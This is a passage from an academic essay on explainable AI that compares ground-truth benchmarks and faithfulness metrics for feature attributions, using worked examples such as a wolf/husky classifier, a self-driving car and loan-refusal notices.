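where $s_i(e,t)$ is 1 if person $i$ gets the task right with the explanation and 0 otherwise. The score for a digit classifier had no term for the reader. This one has a term for the reader and another for the task, but once they are fixed, two researchers who run the same test should get about the same result.

The experiment on sentence order shows how far such a score can depend on the person. Each comprehension question had one correct answer for everybody. Munduku and Negre also assigned the borrowed orders one to one, so every order was read once by the person it belonged to and once by somebody else. The gap between 86.5% and 66.0% must therefore come from the match between order and reader, not from some orders being better than others.

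The score can depend on the situation as well. In the experiment with the plates, the photographs were better when the AI was wrong, and the list was slightly ahead when it was right. If the AI errs in a fraction $q$ of cases, and people behave as they did in the experiment, the photographs lead to more correct decisions overall when

$$0.78(1-q) + 0.63q > 0.81(1-q) + 0.48q$$

which holds when $q$ is greater than 1/6, or about 17%. (The exact threshold deserves little trust, since the three-point lead of the list could be chance.) A hospital whose AI errs in 5% of cases and one whose AI errs in 25% might then be right to choose different explanations. They would have nothing to disagree about, because each could accept the other's figures.

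A benchmark may need fewer groups if it measures outcomes instead of preferences, but this isn't guaranteed. Lage and colleagues found that extra concepts slowed people down in both versions of their experiment and in all three tasks, and they hope for common design principles. But the two versions used different words for the same logical structure, and nearly all the participants came from the United States or Canada. In the experiment on sentence order, by contrast, the best explanation differed from person to person.

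Outcome measures also need a task with a right answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the apartment with three bathrooms, so it had no selling price, and they could only measure how far people moved away from an implausible prediction. It is even less clear whether someone should accept a concert recommendation. Someone still has to decide which task matters, and how many more seconds of a driver's attention are acceptable for one more correct prediction.

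These results support taking "what users count as good" to mean what serves their purpose, not what they like. Explanations may still rank differently for users with different purposes, but each score can be objective. In these experiments, people's answers could be checked against facts such as the fat content of a meal or the price of an apartment, so no reference explanation was needed.

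## What could serve as ground truth for an explanation

The argument from differing users also depends on its third premise, that no standard independent of users can supply the reference answers. Several research groups have built benchmarks based on such a standard, with reference answers fixed in advance and explanations scored against them by computer. An explanation therefore gets the same score whether its user is an engineer or a driver. If these benchmarks work, premise 3 is false for at least one aspect of an explanation.

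The benchmarks differ in what they fix. Most deal with feature attributions, where the question is which parts of an input were the reason for the output. Three kinds of answer key are in use:

- A *data key* marks the features that determine the correct label, given how the data came about.
- A *model key* marks the features that make a difference to one particular model's output, whether or not they should.
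- An *annotators' key* marks the reasons people give for the label when they look at the input.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, choose the model key over the data key because they want an explanation to describe how the model reached its output, even if the model relies on an accidental correlation.

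Another possible ground truth is a user's verdict on a finished explanation. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, point out that such a verdict applies only to the explanations reviewed, and that seeing an explanation may bias the reviewer. If people instead mark the input before seeing any explanation, researchers can use the marks to score any number of later methods. Dembinsky and colleagues cite studies in which people's ratings of the same explanation changed with the task and the raters' cultural background.

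### Wolves, huskies and snow

The three keys can give different answers for a single picture. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow, or a light area at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal looked like, so it labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

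The paper introduced an explanation method called LIME, which hides patches of a picture, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For the misclassified husky, LIME marked the snow. That is correct by the model key but completely wrong by an annotators' key, because a person who marks what shows the animal's breed will circle the animal. A faulty method that highlighted the animal in every picture would score perfectly against the annotators' key while being wrong about the classifier every time.

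The data key is harder to state. The pictures were labelled by animal, so the animal determines the label. But in the 20 training pictures, snow predicts the label as well as the animal does, and you can't tell from the pictures alone which of the two a classifier will learn. A data key therefore has to specify whether it marks what determines the label or everything that correlates with it, and in which data. Ribeiro and colleagues give another example, a text classifier that correctly classified 94% of newsgroup posts but only 57% of web pages on the same two topics. Author names and header lines correlated with the topic in the posts but didn't help predict it on the web pages.

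"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether explanations helped people judge a classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw the explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. No control group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. But the explanations could expose the classifier's flaw only because they marked the snow, which an annotator would have left out.

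### What human marks measure

Mohseni and Ragan built a benchmark from annotators' marks. Ten people, none of them experts in the pictures' subjects, drew outlines on 100 ImageNet images with a stylus. The researchers asked them to circle the area most important for recognising the object, or the part without which they could not recognise it. They then combined the ten outlines for each image into one mask that gives more weight to pixels that more people included. For text, two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted the words that indicated the topic of newsgroup articles on electronics and medicine.

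Mohseni and Ragan then used the image masks to score LIME's explanations of Inception, an image classifier from Google. LIME's precision, the share of its highlighted pixels that lay inside the human mask, was 0.39. Its recall, the share of the mask that it highlighted, was 0.58. The researchers attributed the low precision to LIME highlighting irrelevant regions. In a picture of a cat, for instance, two of the highlighted patches were not on the cat. Mohseni and Ragan hope that future methods will agree more closely with the masks.

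But Inception may have used those two patches, since many pictures of cats contain sofas and a classifier can learn that association. Nobody removed the patches to see whether the classifier still predicted "cat", so the benchmark cannot show whether LIME made an error or correctly identified that the classifier relies on sofas.

The annotators were asked to mark the part of the image without which they could not recognise a cat. This is a removal test on people, and a sensible way to find out what people need to recognise one. The masks are therefore ground truth for human recognition, but at best a guess about what a classifier needs.

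In the husky example, an outline of the dog is a wrong account of the wolf classifier even if everyone draws the same one. Yang and colleagues call such marks objective in uncontentious tasks because people agree on them, but they use the marks to evaluate persuasibility, not fidelity.

### Data made to order

Researchers who make their own data know what determines the label, and they can remove accidental correlations so that a model has nothing else to learn from. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which tests heatmap methods, calls ground truth in real datasets "fundamentally ill-defined". The outline of a bird in a photograph is not a reliable ground truth, because the model may also have used the background. Many ImageNet classes appear mainly against particular backgrounds. The paper's own dataset places six geometric shapes on crowded pictures from *Where's Waldo?*, where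 the background gives no clue to the shape. A model that names the shapes correctly must have used the shapes themselves, so the paper considers their outlines a reasonable ground truth.

This argument for treating a data key as a model key has gaps. *XAI-Units* (2025) objects that training produces imperfect models, which may not rely on the features their designers intended. Even accurate models can differ. The paper refers to the *Rashomon effect*, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. One network might recognise a triangle by its three corners and another by the slope of one side. A heatmap that covered the whole triangle would match the key for both networks, but for the second it would highlight parts of the triangle that the network doesn't use.

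*XAI-Units* tests explanations on networks whose weights its designers set by hand, so they know which features each network uses. This makes the ground truth about as certain as it can be. However, nobody uses such networks for anything but these tests, because real applications train their models on data.

### Removing one part at a time

The remaining option is to train a model in the ordinary way and measure what it responds to. Researchers did this in a road test of CW-Net by removing the traffic cone, and the car still stopped. This is harder with photographs, because blacking out the cyclist leaves a black patch, and a model that has never seen such a patch may react to the patch itself.

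Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, got round this problem by drawing their own animals. Their benchmark works as follows:

1. Build the inputs from separable parts. Each artificial bird has a plain body with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The available designs make 2,592 possible combinations, and 50 of these serve as species.
2. Train a classifier on 50,000 pictures. Half of the pictures go through a step that randomly removes anything from none to all five of the parts. For an incomplete bird, every species that fits the remaining parts counts as a correct answer.
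3. Take a new picture $x$ and record the model's output $f(x)$ for the species.
4. Draw the same scene again without part $j$ and record the output.
5. Take the difference as the true importance of that part:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus j)$$

6. Add up the numbers that the explanation assigns within each part, and compare its ranking of the parts with the ranking by $g_j$.

Suppose the model's output for a species is 8.0 with the whole bird, 3.0 without the beak and 7.5 without the feet. The beak then has an importance of 5.0 and the feet 0.5. A heatmap that puts more weight on the feet than on the beak is wrong about this model, whoever reads it. The model has already seen birds without beaks, so the change in output reflects the missing beak rather than an unfamiliar kind of image.

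The score for the last step is 1 if the rankings always agree, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are always reversed. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods, and the best one scored 0.79. ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answers by showing similar patches from its training pictures, scored 0.24, so its ranking was closer to reversed than to correct.

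Hesse and colleagues call this kind of correctness a weakness of every method they tested. The methods may misjudge how important the parts are, or a list with one number per part may be too simple to describe what the model does. The formula for $g_j$ has the same limitation. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, removing either one may barely change the output, so both score near zero even though the model needs at least one of them. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the only complete causal account is the model itself, which nobody can comprehend, so the key has to be an approximation.

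*FunnyBirds* also takes ground truth from the design of its data where it can. The designers know which sets of parts are sufficient to identify each species, and a classifier that is nearly always right must be using at least one of those sets. There may be several, so an explanation gets credit for the set it matches best. Knowing the data narrows down what the model could be doing but doesn't show exactly which parts it uses.

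Comparing different forms of explanation requires further choices. Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's output as a map of important and unimportant pixels, without numbers, so they gave it 0 both for ranking the parts and for telling one species from another. For one network, LIME scored 0.91 for finding the parts that matter but only 0.30 overall. They warn readers to compare different kinds of explanation with caution.

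### Silhouettes, curves and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to three other kinds of data. For the first, they turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes. For the second, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded its distance from the centre at every step, which gives a curve of up to 1,251 numbers. To "remove" the wings from the curve, they removed them from the picture and traced the outline again. The third kind is a table with three features between 0 and 1. There a network learns to say whether

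$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

They tested nine methods, though not all of them on every kind of data. The table shows the average overlap between each explanation and the key, where 1 means that both distribute importance in the same way:

| | Silhouettes | Curves | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
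| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP, two versions | – | 0.39 and 0.42 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently faithful, which seems fair, but their table is less useful for ranking the methods. On silhouettes, LIME comes last by overlap and first by the other two metrics. It separated the bird from the background well but divided importance among the bird's parts poorly. All three metrics used the same ground truth, so someone still had to decide which kind of error is worse.

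The 0.98 needs a closer look. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did not remove a feature from the table. They lowered it by 0.01 and recorded the change in output, which keeps the input within the range that the network knows. The Gradient method computes how fast the output changes with each feature, and over so small a step that is nearly the same quantity:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

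So the method's success on the table follows almost directly from the definition of the key.

A different definition would have produced a different answer key. At the input (1, 0.5, 0.5), lowering $x_1$ by 0.01 reduces the weighted sum by about 0.00006, while lowering $x_2$ by the same amount reduces it by 0.0028. By this test, $x_2$ is far more important. If each feature is set to zero instead, the sum falls by 0.5 for $x_1$ and only 0.18 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranks higher. (The network's output is not the sum itself, but both rankings also hold for the output if it rises with the sum.) Both results are facts about the model, but the first test measures the effect of a small change and the second measures a feature's whole contribution.

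*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) used a data key for the same function, with an added feature that has no effect. In that key, $x_1$ is always the most important feature because it has the largest weight in the formula. LIME ranked second in this test but last in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' table. The two tests also used different models and metrics, so the choice of key may not fully explain the difference.

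### Correctness before methods

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should define a correct explanation before designing an algorithm to produce one. Instead, they design an algorithm and show that it does something useful on a few datasets, without ever defining what it should produce. One of the paper's examples is LIME, whose inventors did not specify which features it should highlight, so its output became the definition of importance. The same objection applies, more mildly, to a benchmark that defines importance by the effect of a 0.01 step if its designers don't specify who needs to know that effect.

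Their main argument uses a very small model. Put in terms of the car, suppose a sensor measures the distance to the cyclist but reads too low when it is warm, and a thermometer tells the model by how much. If $Y$ is the true distance, $X_2$ the error and $X_1$ the reading, then

$$X_1 = Y - X_2, \qquad f(X_1, X_2) = X_1 + X_2 = Y$$

If the true distance is 12 metres and the error is 3, the sensor reads 9, and the model adds 3 to get 12. The thermometer reading alone carries no information about the cyclist's position. It improves the prediction only by cancelling the noise in the other feature. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*.

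A data key gives the thermometer zero importance because temperature has no statistical association with the distance. A model key based on removal gives it an importance of 3 metres because the output drops from 12 to 9 when zero replaces the error in the model's input. The keys disagreed about the snow because the wolf classifier was bad, but here they disagree even though the model is perfect.

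Even the phrase "what the model responds to" is ambiguous here. If the real sensor warms up until the error is 4 metres, its reading falls to 8 and the output stays at 12. The output therefore doesn't change when the real temperature changes, but it does change when only the temperature value the model receives is altered. Because of such examples, Haufe and colleagues question the idea that a model "uses" a feature at all.

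Many popular methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, assign importance to suppressors, and they score better for doing so on tests that delete features. Haufe and colleagues warn that this can mislead people in practice. If an explanation of a hiring model assigns high importance to the applicant's sex, an auditor may conclude that the model discriminates, when it might be subtracting the influence of sex from another feature. They therefore propose, as a minimum condition, that a method call a feature important only if the feature is statistically associated with what the model predicts.

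The condition makes sense for an auditor or a scientist. It would mislead a developer who wants to know which inputs the car can do without, because a car with its thermometer unplugged would misjudge the distance by 3 metres. Haufe and colleagues themselves describe people with different questions. A regulator asks whether a protected attribute unduly affects hiring, a physician asks whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer asks which features the model uses at all. They write that "no single explanation can be the answer to all three questions".

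Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first find out what users need to know, then turn each need into a formal problem with its own definition of correctness. Only then should researchers design a method, analyse it mathematically, test it on data with a known answer, and finally improve qualities such as robustness. Users shape the first two steps, but their approval is not used to test correctness. The weak point is the translation from a need into a formal problem, because, as Haufe and colleagues admit, nobody can readily prove that a formal definition captures what the user meant. They recommend that teams from several disciplines agree on the definition.

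This makes premise 3 false in one sense and true in another. Once the question is fixed, the answer doesn't depend on users. The thermometer contributes 3 metres under one definition and nothing under the other. But no fact about the model determines which definition to use. Van Fraassen reached much the same result in his account of why-questions, and here it comes from researchers trying to make explanation an exact science.

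### Two correct explanations for one driver

A model key is most useful for identifying wrong explanations, such as one that blames the parked van when the car brakes just the same without it. But two very different explanations can both agree with the key, such as the sentence "braking for a cyclist" and a table of the measured effect of each of 40 objects in the scene. The key can't show that the sentence is better for a driver, because it contains no information about how long either takes to read or what the driver has to decide. A benchmark that ranks the two must therefore base its ranking on something other than the key.

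The overall score in *FunnyBirds* gives equal weight to finding the parts that matter, ranking them correctly, and telling one species from another. Those weights are a choice, like the share of the total that went to engineers in the averaging example. Hesse and colleagues left out *compactness*. A heatmap takes up more computer memory than a complicated formula but is easier to understand, and they do not believe that anyone can measure this difference without involving people. The benchmark therefore omits the quality on which the driver and the engineer were meant to disagree. Hesse and colleagues doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods, and they present their work as a way to find strengths and weaknesses rather than to produce a ranking.

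### From drawn birds to real models

A method that fails on drawn birds may not fail on photographs, but Hesse and colleagues give some reasons to expect similar results. When they added real background pictures and textured parts, the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. When they trained a few of the networks a second time, the overall scores changed by at most 0.039. Some of their findings also match earlier work, such as a study with human participants that reached a similar conclusion about ProtoPNet.

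Rankings of explanation methods on drawn birds can't be checked against rankings on photographs, because the photographs have no answer key. Even on drawn birds, the ranking changes from one network to another. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, beat Integrated Gradients by 0.86 to 0.85 on an older network but lost by 0.66 to 0.82 on a vision transformer, a newer design. The classifiers were also trained on birds with missing parts. This makes the removal test fair, but ordinary classifiers haven't had this training and may rely on their inputs differently.

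Haufe and colleagues say that benchmarks with known answers can only partly validate a method, since no set of artificial data covers every realistic situation. Such benchmarks are better at refuting a method, because one clear failure disproves the claim that it works in general. However, a failure can also result from how the test was set up. KernelSHAP's score of 0.01 on the curves appears to refute it, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect that the score comes partly from the small set of comparison data they used to save computing time.

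The developer of a self-driving car can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring a key for the car's own model. A simulator can render thousands of scenes with and without each cyclist, van or traffic cone. The developer then has to show that the model responds to simulated scenes as it does to real ones, which a smaller number of track tests could check. The key would be valid only for that model, and the developer would have to measure it again after retraining.

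## Whether faithfulness to the model has a single right answer

A developer who can rerun the braking scene without the cyclist or the van learns facts about the model that hold for every user. Scoring an explanation against those facts requires a formula, and researchers have proposed many. Dembinsky and colleagues assign 18 of their 41 groups of metrics fully to faithfulness and three more partly to it, and they find no universally accepted way to measure it. If the formulas all ranked explanations the same way, engineers and drivers would share one ranking for faithfulness, and premise 3 would be false for this part of quality. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test whether the rankings match.

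### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

ERASER's comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence after one deletes the rationale, has a counterpart. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output it gave to input $x$, such as the probability of "brake", and let $x^R$ be the input with only the rationale $R$ kept. DeYoung and colleagues define *sufficiency* as

$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^R)$$

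Sufficiency is the drop in the score when the model's input is only the rationale, so lower is better, whereas higher is better for comprehensiveness.

*Infidelity* is a metric for feature attributions and comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). One disturbs the input by a random amount $I$ and compares the change that the attribution $\phi$ predicts with the change that occurs:

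$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The term $\phi^\top I$ multiplies each feature's importance by the amount subtracted from that feature and sums the results. An infidelity of zero means the attribution predicted every change correctly.

### A car with two obstacle detectors

Suppose a car brakes if its camera detects an obstacle or its radar does, and this time both do. The output is 1 for braking and 0 otherwise. The windscreen wipers are also on, but they have no effect on braking.

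| Rationale | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0 | 0 |
| Radar | 0 | 0 |
| Camera and radar | 0 | 1 |
| Wipers | 1 | 0 |

The camera's detection is enough to make the car brake, so the rationale "camera" gets a perfect score for sufficiency. Without that detection, the radar would still trigger the brakes, so the same rationale gets the worst score for comprehensiveness. If the car braked only when both the camera and the radar detected something, "camera" would get a perfect score for comprehensiveness and the worst score for sufficiency.

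Both scores are correct. An engineer who asks whether the camera can stop the car by itself needs the first, and one who asks whether the car would still have stopped with a broken camera needs the second.

A rationale that names both detectors does best on both metrics, but one that names every feature in the input does equally well, because keeping every feature preserves the output and removing every feature destroys it. The metrics therefore need a limit on length, which the model does not determine. DeYoung and colleagues average their scores over several lengths, from 1% to 50% of the words in a text. If the limit is one detector, no rationale does well on both metrics.

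Infidelity gives different answers depending on how one disturbs the input. Let the attribution be $a$ for the camera and $b$ for the radar, and let a disturbance switch off one detection or both:

| Disturbances | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| One detector at a time | 0 for each |
| Both detectors together | Any two numbers that add up to 1 |
| Camera, radar, or both, equally often | 1/3 for each |

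The last row comes from minimising $\tfrac{1}{3}\left[a^2 + b^2 + (a + b - 1)^2\right]$. In the first row, the best explanation of the braking is that neither detector mattered. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* reports more generally that many existing explanation methods minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of disturbance. The choice of disturbances for a benchmark therefore largely determines which method scores best.

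### Metrics that prefer opposite explanations

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The detectors are not quite an example of this, because "camera" and "camera and radar" tie on sufficiency.

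Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three attributions, and for the two rationale metrics they take each attribution's two highest-ranked features as the rationale:

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
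|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The first gives the exact effect of removing each feature, so its infidelity is zero, but keeping only its two top features preserves just 1 of the 20 points. The model is fully known, so measurement error doesn't contribute to the conflict. Shanklin and colleagues chose the numbers to produce the reversals, so the example proves that metrics can conflict but not that they often do.

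### An incomplete requirement

To locate the conflict, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing metrics in one form:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Each metric requires three choices:

- *Comparisons* ($\nu$): which altered inputs to compare with the original
- *Success* ($\ell$): which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
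- *Aggregation* ($\mathcal{A}$): how to combine the results into one score

Comprehensiveness compares the original input only with the input without the rationale, and counts a large drop in the score as success. Infidelity uses many disturbed inputs, counts it as success when the explanation correctly predicts the change in the score, and averages the results. Each rewritten metric ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

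Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single requirement: what an explanation claims about the model must be accurate. But the requirement leaves open what the explanation claims. For example, the explanation "camera" can mean that the camera was enough for the model's output or that the car needed it to get that output. An attribution can be a prediction about changes, a ranking, or just a way to select the top few features. The explanation's use has to determine which claim is meant before anyone can check it. This view differs from two other accounts of why metrics could disagree, which are that the metrics measure one quantity with different errors, as two inaccurate thermometers do, or that people have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do about fairness.

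This fits the detectors well. However, the common form includes only metrics that judge an explanation by the model's outputs for the original and altered inputs, so the eight metrics had to share that standard of accuracy. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge a possible alternative standard, under which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it.

The two standards can give different answers. Suppose the car's software checks the camera first and consults the radar only if the camera has found nothing. When both could detect an obstacle, the software never consults the radar, so a programmer who traces the code would name only the camera. Software that checks the radar first would brake in exactly the same situations, so each of the three formulas would give the same result for both programs. Tomov's claim that CW-Net is "causally faithful" is likewise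 about what happens inside the planner. The explanation's purpose may settle this dispute too, since a programmer needs to know the order of the checks and a passenger doesn't, but the eight metrics provide no evidence that it does.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues test their view on a case where the law requires an explanation. A US lender that refuses credit has to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Official guidance says these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method to choose the reasons.

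Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that uses *Shapley values*, which divide a joint effect among the factors that produce it. The method starts from the profile of an approved applicant and switches the factors one by one to the refused applicant's values, recording how much each switch raises the predicted risk. A factor's share is its average contribution over all possible orders of switching. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

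In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (overdue payments) adds 3 by itself, and credit inquiries add 2.5. The scores are log-odds of default, so a fall of 4 divides the odds by about 55.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
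|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

History and utilization get 2 each because the one switched later receives the whole 4, and each comes later in half of the orders. A notice with room for two reasons therefore names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilization alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries would. If the score were 3.5 above the limit for approval, paying down the credit cards would be enough, but the notice would not mention it. If the lender had recorded the utilization wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

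A notice based on the right-hand column would list history and utilization, but correcting both lowers the score by only 4 in total, because the first correction already removes the joint penalty. An applicant who can correct two things does best by correcting delinquency and either history or utilization, which lowers the score by 7. "The two principal reasons" therefore has at least three readings that lead to different notices, although everyone agrees on how the model works.

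Correcting one factor at a time also fails as a general method for assigning weight. Suppose the penalty of 4 applied if *either* history or utilization was bad, and both were. As in the example of the car with two detectors, correcting only one would change nothing, so this method would give neither factor any weight. The Shapley method would still assign 2 to each.

The purpose of the notice helps with some of these choices. The lender has to explain why it refused the applicant rather than approving them (van Fraassen's contrast class), so the comparison should be with someone who only just qualified. One method in the official guidance makes that comparison. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration instead uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor, although their method allows other choices.

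Knowing an explanation's purpose does not settle how to treat joint effects. Dividing a joint effect between factors avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but helping applicants improve or correct their records is a reason to emphasise the factors that would make the most difference. Shanklin and colleagues leave this unresolved, so their claim that use completes the requirement is only partly right. When the purpose doesn't determine the answer, a regulator may simply have to pick a rule.

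### When explanation methods disagree

People who use explanations at work often see a related conflict between explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 nearly always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried when methods differed on which features mattered most, how those features ranked, or whether a feature counted for or against the output. But 24 of the 25 thought the feature scores themselves could not be compared across methods, because different methods compute different quantities.

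In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Krishna and colleagues conclude that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations and that the field needs principled metrics. Better metrics would help if one explanation is wrong. But if the methods answer different questions, both explanations can be right, and the practitioner first has to work out which question matters.

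*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models in a way that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. This could spare practitioners some confusion, but it also changes the model, and two methods can agree without either one answering the practitioner's question.

One interviewee described a loan refusal in which one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal. A result about feature attributions shows how two attributions with opposite signs can both be correct.

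### What an attribution cannot tell its reader

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two mathematical properties. A method is *complete*, in a different sense from the criterion that Liao and colleagues surveyed, if the attributions add up to the gap between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline $\mu$, a set of reference inputs:

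$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

An attribution method is *linear* if, for any model that adds up separate functions of single features, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its function were the whole model. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP (which uses Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

A case with one feature shows the problem. Suppose two models turn the car's speed into a braking score, and the baseline is a car standing still:

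| Speed in km/h | 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

At 50 km/h, completeness requires the attribution for speed to be 0.5 in both models. But a little more speed raises the score in Model 1 and lowers it in Model 2, so a reader who sees only "speed: +0.5" cannot tell which will happen. For Model 2, a method that reports the slope at 50 km/h would give speed a negative sign while SHAP would give it a positive one, and both would be right. The loan applicant's bankruptcy might be a similar case.

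The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user asks about. In this example, standing still is far from 50 km/h. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with suitable behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this second condition.

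Under these assumptions, a complete and linear attribution does not guarantee that a reader can do better than random guessing at whether the model's output rises or falls with a feature, or whether it responds to the feature at all.

The theorem requires the reader's method to work for every model in the class, including very awkward ones, and a weaker guarantee might be enough in practice. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for random polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. In one study they cite, researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain clinical trial eligibility rules had no effect on the survival result, which does not follow.

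They advise defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether the car is more likely to brake at 55 km/h, a user can run the model at that speed. The theorem therefore does not show that questions about a model lack right answers. The attribution of 0.5 correctly measures how far the score is above its value at a standstill, but it is a mistake to read it as the effect of going faster.

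A recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), also claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The argument uses the Rashomon effect: equally good models may depend on different members of a correlated pair, so one stable ranking cannot be faithful to all of them. A computer can check the proof, which guards against errors in the deduction but not against unsuitable definitions. The limit would matter to a scientist who wants one ranking for a whole family of models, and much less to an engineer repairing a particular car.

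### Disagreement that comes from bad measurement

A metric can also fail to measure what it was meant to measure. *Deletion*, a popular metric for heatmaps, replaces the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how fast the model's score falls. The replacement might be black, blur or noise. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures and found that the ranking of methods depended heavily on which replacement they used.

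They also prove that the best method depends on the replacement even for a linear model, such as $3x_1 + x_2$. At the input (1, 10), setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output more than setting $x_1$ to zero, but the same small amount of noise changes the output more when added to $x_1$. As with the steps of 0.01 in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' table, the effect of a small change is a different measurement from the effect of full removal.

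Other effects of the replacement are plain errors that neither an engineer nor a driver would want in the score, such as a model's reaction to the black patch itself when one covers the cyclist. When Picard and colleagues gave models pictures containing only the replacement, the models still recognised objects in most of them with high confidence. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also produced pictures less like the model's training pictures.

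Using an image generator to fill the gap realistically can make the measurement worse. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a generator would replace the snow with more snow, so the score would hardly change and a correct heatmap would look wrong. Picard and colleagues instead compute a picture for each model that leaves its last layer with no information, which gave a better trade-off than the usual choices. So a benchmark's designers have to rule out bad measurement before they attribute a conflict between metrics to differences in purpose.

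### Judging explanations by prediction

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, try to avoid both answer keys and artificial inputs. They object that metrics based on disturbing the input favour explanation methods that disturb it in the same way. Their own metric, AXE, scores an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output:

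1. Take the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest for an input.
2. Find the $k$ inputs in the dataset that are most similar in those features alone.
3. Guess the model's output for the original input from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for every input, and report the share of correct guesses.

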